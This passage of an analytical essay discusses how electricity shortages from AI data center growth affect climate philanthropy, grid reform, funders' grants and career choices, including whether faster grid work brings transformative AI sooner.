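**Flexible demand.** Varun Sivaram, head of Emerald AI, which works on flexible data centers, told Fortune (2026) that "we couldn't build our way out of this". He is probably right for the next few years, given the waits for turbines and transformers. But if a chip shortage slows data center growth, the grid will have more room and the main benefit of flexible data centers will shrink. Flexible charging for electric cars is a safer choice because it stays useful whether or not data centers grow.

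**Clean firm power** (sources such as nuclear and geothermal that can run at any hour) gains most from AI companies' willingness to pay extra. Ackva and colleagues see an opportunity here but warn that the extra electricity demand may not appear. They point out that attention from AI companies makes progress easier but a donor's money less necessary, so a funder has to estimate both effects.

More broadly, they favor "robust diversification", which means combining projects whose risks offset each other and giving special weight to the worst outcomes. For example, someone who funds advanced reactors, which depend on continued AI demand, could also fund programs to connect heat pumps and electric trucks, which would benefit from spare capacity if that demand fell.

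Local governments can also use a shortage to their advantage if they act while it lasts. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* that competition for sites, grid access and permits gives regions new bargaining power. A region that waits until chips are the limiting factor will have less to bargain with.

### Whether a faster grid brings AI sooner

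Work that relieves an electricity shortage can also bring transformative AI sooner. People who expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty see this as an added benefit, while those who fear that developers can't yet control such systems see it as a drawback because it leaves less time to prepare.

The effect is probably small for any one project. According to Callaway Climate Insights' *A new obstacle to the AI data center rush*, the IEA found that inadequate grids could delay up to 20% of planned data center growth. If that left developers with 20% less power than planned, and reform removed the whole shortfall, they would have 25% more power than without reform. That increase equals about two months of growth in training compute, if compute grows fourfold a year, or under four months of growth in power demand, which is slower. A single state's reform, or one donor's share of it, would account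 for much less. If chips are the tighter limit, the effect on training is close to zero.

The size of the effect also varies with the kind of work:

- Flexible connections can bring data centers online within a couple of years, so they speed up AI most.
- A transmission line that opens in 2036 can't hasten anything that happens before then.
- Building efficiency helps data centers only indirectly, through the capacity it frees.
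- Adaptation has almost no effect on AI's pace.

Someone who wants AI to slow down could therefore still work on most of this list. They have some reason to avoid speeding up data center connections, or to support rules that make developers give something in return. Carnegie Mellon's slides describe one such rule, a fee for a fast grid connection that would help pay for new clean power. The fee would probably speed up AI while reducing its emissions.

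Keeping electricity scarce is also an inefficient way to slow AI, because developers turn to on-site gas and can cut the computing available to customers before they cut their largest training runs. Still, people who think extra time is very valuable may accept these drawbacks, particularly if they see no prospect of an agreed pause. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous AI is, so better energy forecasts won't resolve it.

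### What funders have said and paid for

Climate funders have mostly treated AI as a new source of electricity demand. Founders Pledge's climate fund granted $38.8 million in 2025 (*Climate Fund Impact Report*, 2025). The largest grant, $22.8 million, went to DEPLOY/US, which supports conservative groups working on climate and clean energy. That grant included $4 million for permitting and $7 million for innovation policy.

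In 2026 the fund received another $60 million from an anonymous donor. Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026) names the Iran war and the energy crisis that followed as the biggest influence on the fund's choices. The fund aims to spend donations within a year because it thinks the value of a climate grant falls quickly with time. That suits someone who expects AI soon, though the fund gives other reasons for it. But some of these grants are meant to build organizations over many years, so their results may come long after the money is spent.

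Other funders disagree about whether to improve data centers or stop them. The nonprofit investor Elemental Impact wants data centers to be early customers for better cooling, energy storage and low-carbon building materials, according to Axios' *Tech giants back new data center climate initiative* (2026). Elemental invests, and technology companies test the products at their own sites, according to ESG Dive. These products could be useful well beyond AI, but they would lose their test sites if data center construction slowed.

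The Climate Emergency Fund supports the opposition to data centers and aims to raise $4.5 million in 2026 for this work, including training and staff for local campaigns. It highlights a New Jersey group that wants a statewide moratorium tying construction to renewable energy. An opinion article in Common Dreams urges other donors to support the opposition too. It claims that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that none of this came from a philanthropic strategy.

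The $4.5 million is close to what Founders Pledge gave for permitting in 2025. Two climate funders are spending similar amounts on work that pushes the pace of data center construction in opposite directions, though neither states that it aims to change when AI arrives. Both amounts are tiny next to the $6 billion that foundations gave for climate mitigation in 2024, a figure the Packard Foundation quotes.

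Funding for work on the environmental effects of technology is also scarce, at only 2% of grants on technology and society, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Funders' briefing*. Project Drawdown's *Data centers can't come at the cost of community health* identifies privately powered data centers as the greatest concern. The evidence on on-site gas supports that focus better than it supports opposing every project.

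Coefficient Giving has addressed transformative AI more directly in its global health work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's call for $10 million to $30 million of research and policy work on health and wellbeing as AI advances, particularly in poorer countries. The call excludes projects that mainly build new AI tools. Energy funders could copy this approach by asking applicants how their results would change if AI came early or late. A preprint, *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, raises a similar question for climate researchers, arguing that AI risks may arrive before many climate impacts do.

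New AI fortunes could also pay for climate work. Heatmap quotes an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $220 billion. That money would shrink if a shortage made investors lose faith in AI, just when clean power projects were losing AI companies as customers. A group that works on clean firm power should therefore seek some donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI.

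### Choosing a career

A person who prepares for a late date mainly gives up working time to train. Suppose someone could start useful work next year and continue for 35 years, or train for five years first and then work for 30. With no chance of AI arriving, training is worthwhile if it makes each later year at least 1.17 times as productive. That threshold rises to about 1.3 if AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, and to about 1.7 if the chance is 10%.

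Those thresholds are high but plausible. An engineer who can design grid connections may well contribute more than 1.7 times as much as someone without the training. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

Training for a single technology is riskier than learning about power systems, permitting or electricity pricing, because a shortage could end before the technology is ready. People with the broader knowledge can move from data centers to factories or household heating. AI may automate part of this work before it transforms the economy, so someone planning a long course should also ask which of its skills employers will still pay for when the course ends.
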